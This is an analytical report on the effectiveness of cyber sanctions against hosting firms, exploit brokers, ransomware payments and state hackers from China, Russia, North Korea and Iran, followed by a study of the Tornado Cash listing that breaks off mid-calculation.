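"Bulletproof" hosting firms rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them. In early 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia listed ZServers, a Russian firm that ransomware gangs used. In its July 2026 package, the EU listed another bulletproof host, Media Land, along with its owner, Alexander Volosovik, and a sister company, ML.Cloud. Listing all three makes sense because Volosovik could otherwise have moved the customers from one company to the other.

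The Russian hosting firm Aeza tried something similar. After the US Treasury listed it in July 2025, it moved part of its infrastructure to Hypercore, a British company, which the Treasury listed that November. Aeza gained about four months from the move, which suggests a government has to keep watching a hosting firm after listing it. But Aeza also had to move equipment and reassure customers, and customers who have to change servers every few months may look for another host.

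Exploit brokers buy and sell methods of breaking into software. American authorities say Operation Zero, a Russian broker, bought at least eight stolen exploits from a former employee of a US defence contractor. The exploits were "zero-days", which rely on flaws unknown to the software's maker. The contractor had developed them solely for the United States and its allies, but Operation Zero allegedly sold them to at least one unauthorised user.

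On 24 February 2026 the Treasury listed the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates under the cyber sanctions order. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the State Department also used PAIPA, the American law on stolen trade secrets, for the first time, against Zelenyuk, the company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

An exploit broker needs people to sell to it, and some of the best researchers live in countries that enforce American sanctions. A researcher in Texas who finds a flaw can no longer legally sell it to Operation Zero. The listing would not have stopped the contractor's employee, who was already committing a crime and later pleaded guilty. It is more likely to affect sellers who want to make money legally, since they can choose another broker. This benefit is plausible, but there is little evidence for it because the United States has not announced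 any measure of whether Operation Zero now buys fewer exploits.

### Who checks a ransom payment

Governments write the sanctions lists, but private firms do most of the screening. Banks check customers and payments against the lists. When the payment is a ransom, the specialist firm that obtains the cryptocurrency and sends it to the attackers usually does the check. An insurer, a lawyer or an incident response firm may also advise, but the victim's senior managers make the final decision on whether to pay.

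Britain and the United States mostly list people, but a ransom note usually carries only a gang's name. The specialist therefore has to judge whether any of the money is likely to reach a listed person, which one person at the RUSI workshop compared to "rolling the dice". Clues include the cryptocurrency wallet, internet addresses, chat accounts, the malicious code and turns of phrase in the attackers' messages.

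British and American officials have a reason to leave some doubt about when a ransom payment is legal. If they listed a whole strain of ransomware, no victim of that strain could legally pay, and a company without backups might go out of business. Listing people instead leaves victims room to pay, but they can't be sure when paying is safe. Participants had asked the American and British authorities for clearer guidance but had not received it.

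OFAC can fine a company for paying someone it did not know was on its list, and since 2022 Britain's regulator has been able to do the same. But the EU regulation excuses anyone who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that the payment would break the rules. In Britain, reporting the attack to the authorities counts in the payer's favour.

When the workshop met, no authority had fined or censured anyone for a ransom payment that broke sanctions, although there were public allegations of such payments. Fear of a fine still had an effect. Participants described victims who hesitated to pay and brokers who refused payments they considered too risky.

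However, fear of violating sanctions does not deter every firm. One broker at the workshop had refused to pay a ransom because some of the money seemed likely to go to a sanctioned target. The client hired another firm, which paid. Some firms reportedly pay the attackers in secret and bill the client for an "IT solution". One participant pointed out that the workshop may have understated this problem, since careless brokers are less likely to attend a meeting about compliance.

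Fining the worst brokers would do more good than fining victims, because a broker handles many ransoms and can learn from a penalty, while a hospital may face a ransom demand only once. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Britain plans to make victims report an intended payment before they send it, so that the authorities can block it if it would breach sanctions. This would make it harder for victims to shop around among brokers, and would oblige officials to answer quickly, which they have so far avoided doing.

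### When caution goes too far

Imperfect checks can block legal payments. Suppose brokers check 200 ransom demands, ten of which would send money to a listed person. They correctly flag eight of the ten but also wrongly flag 10% of the other 190. They then refuse 27 payments, 19 of them lawful, and let two illegal ones through. These figures are invented, but false alarms often outnumber correct flags when a test is for something rare.

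A wrongly refused payment may help a company with good backups, because it saves the ransom and deprives criminals of income. But if a hospital cannot open its patient records, every extra day may delay treatment, and the harm falls on a victim who has done nothing wrong. The workshop advised Britain to set out which technical clues to use and how to weigh them, which would reduce both kinds of error.

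A ban on all ransom payments would remove the guesswork, and the British government intends one for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Sanctions would then hardly matter for those victims, but the ban would be hardest on the organisations that provide the most essential services. WiredGov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* makes the more modest proposal of encouraging victims to work with experts who can check for sanctions and suggest alternatives to paying.

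A company that expects officials to treat it as a suspect may pay a ransom quietly and not report the attack. Investigators then lose the wallet addresses and messages that would help them identify the next target. The promise of lighter treatment for those who report is therefore worth keeping, even when the payment turns out to be illegal.

### Gaps in the net

Sanctions can still work against people who use cryptocurrency, because anyone can trace payments on most public ledgers and large exchanges can freeze the coins they hold. But a criminal can create a new wallet address in seconds. Until investigators connect that address with a listed person, even an exchange that checks every address against the sanctions list will let the money through.

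The criminal still has to spend the money. Someone like Obertas may exchange the coins for cash, perhaps in a country that does not enforce Western sanctions. Participants at the RUSI workshop said that listing such middlemen and the exchanges they use has made laundering harder. Chainalysis also found that criminals had become less sure where they could safely keep their funds. Launderers will probably charge a higher commission as a result, leaving the gang with less profit. That can deter attacks that were only just profitable, but not the most lucrative ones.

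Companies can also hide who owns them. Under American rules, a company is blocked if listed people together own at least 50% of it, even if the company itself is not listed. If two listed hackers each own 30%, the company is blocked. If they reduce their shares to 24% each, it falls outside the rule, although they may still run it. The Treasury would then have to list the company by name to block it. A bank that checks only the names on the list will miss companies blocked through their owners, so it also needs ownership records, which some countries keep secret.

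Enforcement is weakest in third countries. A bank in Dubai need not obey an EU listing, though it may choose to do so to keep its European business. The United States can add pressure through secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a target even when no American is involved. In August 2026 it prepared to use them more widely against Iran by naming five sectors, including digital assets and technology, in which foreign firms may face such penalties. This gives a foreign cryptocurrency exchange that needs access to dollars a strong reason to turn Iranian hackers away, but much less reason to one that already serves only sanctioned customers.

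Part of the problem in the EU is that nobody measures the results. A RUSI study found limited evidence that EU cyber sanctions had caused major financial disruption, and attributed this to poor monitoring, transparency and coordination of enforcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*. National authorities could publish how much money they have frozen under the cyber regime without naming the account holders. If the total is close to zero, as it may well be for the listed intelligence officers, the EU would have a strong reason to spend its limited time on hosting firms, brokers and launderers instead.

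## Judging whether states changed their behaviour

If governments published how much money each listing froze, the figures would show whether it had hurt the target, but not whether the state behind the hackers had changed its behaviour. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea matter most here because they account for 77% of the state-sponsored operations that the Council on Foreign Relations has tracked since 2005, according to *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*.

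### Why a change is hard to see

State hackers work in secret, so investigators can count only the attacks they detect:

O = A × d

Here O is the number of attacks observed, A is the number carried out and d is the share that investigators detect. Suppose a state carries out 100 intrusions a year and investigators detect 50 of them. The state then tells its hackers to hide their activity better, and the next year investigators detect only 20 out of another 100. The observed count has fallen by 60%, but the number of intrusions hasn't changed. A listing could have this effect, because the evidence published with it can show hackers how investigators caught them.

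There is also no comparison group. Suppose a listed unit's attacks fall from 40 a year to 30, while those of a similar unlisted unit rise from 40 to 50. The listing seems to have prevented 20 attacks rather than ten, because the listed unit would probably have become busier too. If the unlisted unit's attacks had also fallen to 30, the listing would seem to have prevented none. A similar unit is hard to find, because governments tend to list hackers after their worst attacks. The year after an attack like NotPetya is likely to be calmer whether or not anyone imposes sanctions.

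Governments rarely use sanctions alone. *Unpacking US Cyber Sanctions* (Peters and MacConaghy, 2021) reports that American prosecutors indicted about half of the people and organisations that the Treasury had sanctioned over hacking by the end of 2020, either before the sanctions or at the same time. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022), a dissertation on such indictments, credits one with stopping the Iranian criminals behind the SamSam ransomware, whose attacks stopped once prosecutors published the charges. But on the day the charges were published, in November 2018, the Treasury also sanctioned two Iranians who had exchanged the ransoms for local currency, so either measure could explain why the attacks stopped.

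Hackers may also change their methods instead of stopping. One Chinese group relied on the same tools from 2009 until 2014, when a public report exposed one of them. The group then replaced many of its tools and carried on, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye.

Showing that sanctions changed a state's behaviour requires evidence that the targeted conduct fell after the threat or the listing, while the state's other hacking continued. Several security companies with different customers should see the fall, and the hackers should not have moved on to other victims. Ideally, a defector or an intercepted message would confirm that sanctions were the reason. None of the four cases meets this standard.

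### How researchers have studied the question

The London think tank RUSI held the first meeting of its Cyber Sanctions Taskforce in September 2025. Current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the EU discussed state hacking with researchers and private threat analysts. RUSI then published their views without naming them and added material from official documents and earlier research. This method is useful because the best-informed people can rarely speak publicly about the subject. But one meeting cannot establish what caused a state to change its behaviour, and some participants may have helped to impose the sanctions they were judging. RUSI found little consistent data on whether sanctions listings freeze assets, reduce hacking or deter it.

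Vera Rusinova and Ekaterina Martynova used public cases instead. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, their study in the *Israel Law Review*, covers at least 20 episodes between January 2015 and August 2022. They examined the law and, like the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, distinguished between coercing, constraining and signalling. They left out threats that governments never carried out, including the 2015 threat to sanction China, which is the best candidate for a success.

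Their figures also show roughly how rarely state attacks lead to sanctions. Twenty episodes of sanctions in about seven and a half years is fewer than three a year, while observers reported about 88 suspected state operations in 2020. If 2020 was typical, about 3% of known operations led to sanctions. The true figure could be higher, because one round of sanctions may cover several operations, or lower, because many operations remain secret. Most of the 88 were espionage, which governments seldom punish with sanctions. Still, 3% is consistent with the low chance of punishment that makes many attacks worthwhile.

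Nguyen's dissertation compiles a dataset of American hacking indictments against foreigners who were unlikely ever to face trial, then uses case studies to examine the hackers' motives. It concludes that indictments can deter hackers who want status but tend not to deter those who want money. It also argues that sanctions deter when threatened but not when imposed. Case studies can make it plausible that deterrence depends on motive, but Nguyen inferred the motives from the hackers' behaviour.

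Peters and MacConaghy cite a 2019 finding by the US Congress's audit office that the Treasury and other departments assess how sanctions affect particular targets, but not whether sanctions achieve the government's overall goals. When a House subcommittee asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin in March 2020 whether cyber sanctions were effective, he replied, "I do think our sanctions programs work."

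Private companies have published figures on Chinese intrusions and North Korean thefts. There appears to be no comparable public series for Russia or Iran, so the evidence on them comes mainly from individual attacks.

### China: a threat, a promise and an earlier decline

In the summer of 2015 newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals over the theft of American trade secrets. Fortune (2015) noted that this would have been the first use of the cyber sanctions order Obama had signed in April. About a week before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Obama told American business leaders that the planned measures would put "significant strains" on relations if the two countries did not resolve the issue. Xi's envoy Meng Jianzhu reportedly met the secretary of state and other senior officials.

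On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying on governments or armed forces. The United States did not impose the sanctions it had threatened. The threat met several conditions for successful coercion, since the demand was narrow, Xi's visit set a deadline and Chinese companies had a lot of foreign business to lose.

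FireEye's figures appear to show a steep fall in Chinese intrusions. The company reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of which affected American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the monthly figures as more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, a fall of over 90%. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

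The monthly figures may make the drop in new attacks look steeper than it was. Four months at the April 2014 level would exceed the total of 262, so FireEye must have counted each intrusion in every month it was active. A year-long intrusion would appear in twelve monthly totals. The figures for the last few months are probably also too low, because victims often discover an intrusion long after it began. Neither point accounts for the whole fall.

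The timing is a bigger problem for the view that the agreement caused the decline. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and about nine months before the sanctions order existed. It also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and suggested that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The threat of sanctions could therefore explain the promise and perhaps this later drop, but not the start of the decline.

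An American indictment fits the timing of the decline better. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, the first such case against employees of a foreign government. MIT Technology Review reported that John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, pointed to this case when discussing the decline. Nguyen also credits the indictment, arguing that China wanted prestige from its scientific and business success and that a public accusation of theft damaged that prestige.

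Xi's reforms could also help explain the decline. He took charge of a new internet security body in February 2014 and was running a campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends. The army's large reorganisation of its cyber forces came only in December 2015, too late to have started the decline.

*U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) combines the two explanations. Goldsmith, a law professor who had doubted the agreement from the start, suggests that American accusations showed Xi what some military hackers were doing without permission, and that Xi then stopped them for domestic reasons. On this account the two governments were cooperating, even if neither would have called it that. Goldsmith says FireEye gave most of the credit to Xi's reforms, but FireEye's conclusion lists the reforms, public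 exposure and American pressure without ranking them.

Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the Chinese groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In one case, hackers collected data on navigation software at an American technology company. The data could have helped either the Chinese army or a Chinese business. FireEye told Fortune in *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that it could see break-ins but not whether a company later used stolen data in a product. It therefore could not say whether China had broken its promise.

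Other hackers switched to victims in other countries. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky described a flurry of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015, by groups whose tools used Chinese characters. One of the groups had apparently just ended a series of attacks on American energy companies. The United States could count that shift as a success, even though it would have left Japan worse off.

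The threat probably helped to produce the agreement. Participants in the RUSI taskforce also thought that the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the negotiations. The agreement may then have helped to keep intrusions low. The case supports threatening sanctions on a country's companies, but it provides little evidence on the value of freezing the assets of individual hackers.

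### Russia: new attacks after every round

The United States imposed sanctions on the GRU and the FSB in December 2016 over interference in that year's election. Six months later the GRU released NotPetya. In March 2018 the Treasury announced sanctions that cited NotPetya, and the following month four GRU officers drove to The Hague to break into the OPCW's network. They may have planned the trip before the March sanctions, but Moscow could have cancelled it after they were imposed.

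Attacks attributed to Russia continued after the EU also began imposing sanctions. The EU sanctioned Unit 74455 in July 2020, and in April 2022 Ukraine blamed the unit's hacking group, Sandworm, for a failed attack on its power grid. The United States imposed a broad package of sanctions in April 2021 over the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies entered American government networks through a software update. More than four years later, hackers whom the EU and Britain linked to the FSB tried to cut off power in Poland.

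These attacks show that the listings did not stop Russia, but there might have been more attacks without them. The listings' effect is hard to judge after February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. By that October, Western governments and their partners had sanctioned 8,330 people and 1,543 organisations from Russia, according to figures that Rusinova and Martynova cite. A few more names on a cyber list can hardly have mattered much by comparison, and Russia's reasons for attacking Ukraine and its allies had become far stronger.

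Listing some officers may have helped their careers, since participants in the RUSI taskforce said that Russian operatives had sometimes won praise at home. If so, C in the earlier formula would be close to zero or negative.

Russia also relies on criminals, activists and private companies to carry out attacks. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) argues that these proxies make attribution harder and help protect the state from sanctions. But proxies also give the state extra hackers and let it deny involvement, so Russia might have used them even without sanctions. If sanctions did encourage Russia to use proxies, they changed how it attacks without making it attack less.

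In one contrary case, Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang in January 2022, including a man whom American officials linked to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which had cut fuel supplies on the US east coast. Nguyen argues that American indictments helped to prompt the arrests because Moscow wanted to recover its standing. The Treasury had also sanctioned Russian ransomware criminals two months earlier, and President Biden had raised the issue directly with President Putin. The arrests suggest that Russia will sometimes act against criminals when pressed, but none of those arrested was an intelligence officer, and the invasion of Ukraine soon ended such cooperation.

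### North Korea: larger thefts and harder laundering

The US Treasury listed Park Jin Hyok and Chosun Expo in September 2018, North Korea's main state hacking groups in September 2019, and two men accused of laundering for them in March 2020. Two companies that trace cryptocurrency, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, estimate how much North Korea has stolen:

| Period | Estimated theft | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
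| 2023 | $660.5 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| First half of 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| 2026 up to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| 2017 to 30 October 2026 | $12.8 billion | TRM Labs |

The Chainalysis figures come from The Record, the figure for the first half of 2026 comes from Money.pl's *Korea Północna poluje na krypto. Skradziono setki milionów* (2026), and the last two come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The two companies evidently count thefts differently, since Chainalysis found 47 in 2024 alone and TRM Labs counts 100 in nearly ten years. By TRM Labs' count, North Korea's share of the world's losses from cryptocurrency hacks rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in 2026.

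One theft accounts for most of the 2026 total. In late October hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Binance theft was equal to 22% of North Korea's 2025 GDP, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026).

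The 2026 total of $7.4 billion is almost exactly the sum of the $643 million from the first half of the year, the $387 million stolen from the exchange Bitget, and the Binance money. Without Binance, it would be about $1 billion, less than the 2024 figure. Annual totals therefore depend heavily on whether one or two very large attacks succeed, so a quiet year would be weak evidence that sanctions had worked. Over the whole period, though, the sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to stop.

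Sanctions may have made the stolen money harder to spend. Participants in the RUSI taskforce said that sanctions and seizures together had made it far harder for North Korea to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable funds. After the Binance theft, issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) and the security council of the Arbitrum network froze nearly $2.7 billion, or about 42% of the haul. Federal agents later used court orders to recover more of it (Geller, 2026, *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds*).

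Sanctions only partly explain these freezes. A listing makes it illegal for American companies to handle the money, but the issuers could freeze it because they can block their own coins remotely. TRM Labs reported that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer can freeze.

The money also moves too fast for a fixed list of banned addresses to keep up. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves used about 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds. A researcher who tracks North Korean hackers told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Freezing the funds after that would hurt the launderers, who would presumably pay North Korea less next time.

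The thefts would be worthwhile even if North Korea lost much of the money in laundering. Keeping only 21% of what it stole from Binance would leave it with more than keeping every dollar it stole in 2024. Sanctions may therefore have constrained North Korea more than they deterred it, but bigger thefts can easily make up for the extra cost.

Wider sanctions may encourage the thefts, but lifting them would probably not end the hacking. The UN bans most of North Korea's main exports, which gives a government short of foreign money more reason to steal it. However, Lee reports that North Korea has also earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. If a shortage of money were the main cause, the thefts should have eased as this income arrived, but they grew. The comparison is imperfect, because hackers may also have become more skilled. Even so, few legal exports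 could match a theft worth 22% of GDP.

### Iran: the same names keep coming back

In September 2020 the United States sanctioned the hacking group APT39, the front company Rana and 45 people associated with them. In November 2021 it sanctioned six people and the company Emennet Pasargad for trying to influence the 2020 presidential election.

Emennet Pasargad was apparently still active years after the United States listed it. France blames the company for attacks on Charlie Hebdo in 2023 and the Paris Olympics in 2024. Behzad Mesri, whom the Treasury listed in 2018 and accused again in 2026, apparently remained active too. Continued activity by the same targets is stronger evidence that sanctions did not change their behaviour than new attacks by other Iranians would be.

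Participants in the RUSI taskforce nevertheless thought that sanctions had constrained Iranian hackers more directly than Russian ones, by limiting their access to Western technology and financial services. This is plausible, but the United States already bans most trade with Iran. A hacker in Tehran would struggle to open an American bank account or buy American software even without being sanctioned personally, so it is hard to know how much personal sanctions add.

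Nguyen uses an Iranian case to argue that early sanctions can weaken the deterrent effect of an indictment, because hackers already under sanctions have nothing more to fear. Nguyen also describes Iranian hackers shifting towards making money, which is consistent with the Treasury's claim in August 2026 that some members of Mesri's group put their own profits first. Sanctions may have contributed to this shift by closing off legal ways to earn a living, though hackers elsewhere have turned to crime without facing that restriction.

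### Can listings raise costs without reducing attacks?

RUSI argues that cyber sanctions can be useful even if they do not stop an attacker. One participant called the aim "toxification", meaning that sanctioning hackers makes them dangerous to deal with. Exchanges, suppliers and other hackers then avoid them, which makes their operations slower and riskier. Former American officials favoured naming individuals because people keep the same identity and contacts even if their group dissolves or changes its name.

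The taskforce thought listings work better when they follow an attack quickly, and when they are combined with indictments, seizures and diplomatic protests. RUSI concluded that the EU's cyber sanctions had so far served mainly as a signal. Some smaller member states find them useful for that purpose, because they can support a listing without formally accusing another state themselves.

This is a reasonable account of how sanctions affect criminals and their suppliers. It is harder to test for states, because sanctions could have raised a state's costs whether it carries out many attacks or few.

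A better test would measure whether sanctions make hacking more expensive or slower. Suppose launderers took 10% of North Korea's stolen money before a listing and 25% afterwards. The listing would have raised North Korea's costs even if the thefts continued. Investigators could also ask how long a hacking unit needed to replace a listed supplier, or whether it had to offer recruits higher pay. Governments may have some of this information from intercepted messages, but they rarely publish it.

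Sceptics doubt that sanctions do much more than send a message. In RUSI's *Strategic Access, Strategic Pressure*, Anjuli Shere argues that sanctions often had limited success even when Western economic power was at its height. Shere adds that they can harm Western intelligence gathering, because a country that cannot buy Western technology may build its own, which is harder for foreign spies to break into. For example, the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme may have been possible only because Iran used Siemens and Microsoft products.

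Shere's warning applies mainly to export controls and other limits on technology. Freezing a GRU officer's bank account does not cut off access to Russian networks. The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that sanctions change behaviour. The United States has been sanctioning hackers since 2012, but the best evidence that a state changed its conduct still comes from a threat the United States made in 2015 and never carried out.

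### Holding back over Salt Typhoon

In late 2025 Washington reportedly halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over one of the largest spying campaigns ever directed at the United States. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into telecoms companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as the network of a state's Army National Guard. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) carried a Reuters summary of the original Financial Times report. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately respond.

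The reported reason was a trade truce of 30 October 2025. The United States agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China agreed to hold off on requiring export licences for rare earths, minerals that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. In *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (Axios, 2025), an American official said the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". The Treasury had already listed one Chinese company over the campaign in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but the United States reportedly held back from listing the ministry itself.

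There are good arguments for such restraint. Listing a spy agency with few foreign assets would have blocked little money, while losing access to rare earths could have stopped American factories. Matt Pearl, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their approach to China during economic talks, and that Washington could still use indictments, visa restrictions or counter-hacking. But Pearl warned that the United States had made itself "a big target" and hoped the pause was only a short-term tactic.

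In 2015 Obama held back sanctions in return for a promise about hacking, whereas the known terms of the 2025 truce concerned tariffs, rare earths and other trade matters. As far as the public terms show, China avoided the listing without conceding anything on espionage. Washington also paused other measures affecting Chinese telecoms companies, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. A state that expects its economic power to protect it will think punishment less likely, however good the attribution is.

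Governments' restraint in imposing cyber sanctions also skews the evidence on whether they work. Peters and MacConaghy found that by the end of 2020 the United States had listed only two Chinese citizens for carrying out cyber-attacks, neither with known government ties. Most of its targets came from Russia, Iran and North Korea, which trade little with the United States and were already under other sanctions. Governments have therefore used cyber sanctions most often against the states with the least left to lose. Poor results against those states do not prove that sanctions would fail against a state with more to lose, though sanctioning such a state would also do more harm to the sender.

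North Korea may benefit from a different kind of restraint. The US listings of 28 October 2026 came in the same week as the Binance theft but concerned IT workers. When asked about the theft, President Trump said that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it". The Korea Times reported that the administration had been trying to restart talks with Pyongyang. *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a week later the State Department called coordinated sanctions "a strong tool", while South Korea was still considering its own.

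### The four cases compared

The last column rates confidence in what sanctions, or the threat of them, did to each state's conduct.

| Case | Aim | Observed change | Rival explanations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015 | Stop hacking for commercial advantage | A public promise; intrusions fell by over 90% between April 2014 and May 2016, but the fall began before the threat | 2014 indictments; Xi's reforms; quieter methods; a move to other victims | Moderate that the threat helped to secure the promise; low that it caused much of the fall |
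| Russia, 2016–2021 | Deter election interference, sabotage and spying | New attacks after each round; heavy use of proxies | War in Ukraine; much larger sanctions for other reasons | High that listings did not stop the attacks; very low on whether they prevented any |
| North Korea, 2018–2026 | Cut off money for weapons and deter theft | Much larger thefts; laundering apparently harder | Bigger targets and better skills; freezes by coin issuers; need for foreign money | High that listings did not deter theft; moderate that they raised the cost of laundering |
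| Iran, 2018–2026 | Stop hacking and limit hackers' means | Listed people and companies remained active; some hackers turned to profit | Wider trade sanctions; criminal charges; war in 2026 | High that listings did not stop the attacks; low on how far they constrained hackers |

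## Sanctioning software that has no owner: the Tornado Cash case

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a service that North Korean hackers had used to hide stolen cryptocurrency, on the SDN List. OFAC's earlier targets had been people, companies, agencies and governments. Much of Tornado Cash was software that nobody could alter or switch off, and an appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had no power to block that part.

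### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain. Because the ledger is public, anyone who links an address to its owner can trace the owner's payments.

Tornado Cash breaks this trail by mixing many people's money. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when someone sends them money or a command. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 Ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 1 Ether to a new address. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits, an observer with no other clues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one a withdrawal came from, so larger pools give more privacy.

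According to the court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a group including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could at first change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to change, remove or control the pool contracts.

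Other, optional features could still be changed. One is a register of relayers, who pay the network fee for a withdrawal in return for a cut. Without a relayer, the user would first have to send money for the fee to the new address, which could reveal who owned it. Holders of a token called TORN can vote on some of these features, but not on the pools.

Some users had lawful reasons to want privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the six who later sued the Treasury, donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash so that Russian hackers could not trace the gift.

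### Why the Treasury listed it

The U.S. Treasury (2022) said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. American prosecutors and Dutch judges later put the criminal money at between $1 billion and $1.2 billion, so the $7 billion probably includes lawful deposits.

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under the 2015 cyber sanctions order, on the ground that it had given material support to large thefts. Brian Nelson, a senior official, said it had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls". That was a fair complaint against the people who ran the website, since they could have screened its visitors, but it made less sense for the pools, because nobody could add controls to them any more.

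The listing banned Americans from sending money through Tornado Cash or providing it with funds, goods or services. OFAC (2022) called the target an "entity" and identified it by a website and a series of Ethereum addresses. In November 2022 it issued a new listing that included 53 addresses and described the entity as organised through the body in which TORN holders vote. Americans could still read and copy the code, and could apply for a licence to retrieve money stuck in a pool.

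The Treasury's announcement ended with its usual statement that sanctions aim "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in behavior". The behaviour of the pool contracts could not change, so any change had to come from the people connected with them.

### What happened to its use

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare activity before and after the listing. Total weekly transactions fell by 72%. The averages were:

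| Per week | Before the listing | After the listing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The total value of TORN tokens also fell by about 60% within a few days. It had peaked the day before the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the listing.

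The sanctions very likely caused most of the fall in use. The fall was sudden, and it can be explained by the main Tornado Cash websites going offline and some large cryptocurrency exchanges starting to block transactions with the listed addresses. However, Dutch investigators announced Pertsev's arrest four days after the listing, which may also have frightened users, and the study did not compare Tornado Cash with a similar unlisted mixer.

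How far money laundering fell is much harder to estimate, because the study could not separate criminals from other users. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 transactions were criminal before the listing, and 720 then stopped. If only law-abiding users left, the remaining 280 transactions would include all 250 criminal ones. This is an extreme case, but law-abiding users are the most likely to comply with a sanctions list. Their departure still makes laundering harder, because criminals have fewer other transactions to hide theirs among.

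Brownworth and colleagues also report that, after an initial rush of withdrawals, the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 Ether held more on average than before the listing. Only the 100 Ether pool shrank. They conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool.

The comparison is accurate but exaggerates the recovery, because the average before the listing includes early 2020, when the pools were still filling up. After the listing, withdrawals across all the pools exceeded deposits by about 34 a week. The 100 Ether pool, which held most of the money, lost about 4,300 Ether, while the other three pools gained about 2,400 combined. Launderers with large sums to move therefore had fewer deposits to hide among in the pool that suited them best. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) called the results after two years "mixed".

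### Who refused to process its transactions

A transaction on Ethereum takes effect only when it is included in a block, a batch of entries added to the ledger. Specialists called builders usually assemble the blocks, and a randomly chosen proposer picks one to add. A builder could leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and a proposer could refuse blocks that contain them.

For the first year, most block builders did not refuse Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks that included them rose. On 17 August 2023, a federal district court upheld the listing, whose legality had been in doubt. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, according to Brownworth and colleagues.

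Their refusal hardly affected the overall share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. That share fell by 0.18 percentage points after the ruling, which could be due to chance. Without two builders, Titan and Faith, it would have fallen by 0.79 points. Titan, which built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, handled almost all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders still processed.

A simple calculation shows why so few willing builders were enough. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If willing builders make a share p of the blocks, a transaction waits on average

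W = 12 / p seconds

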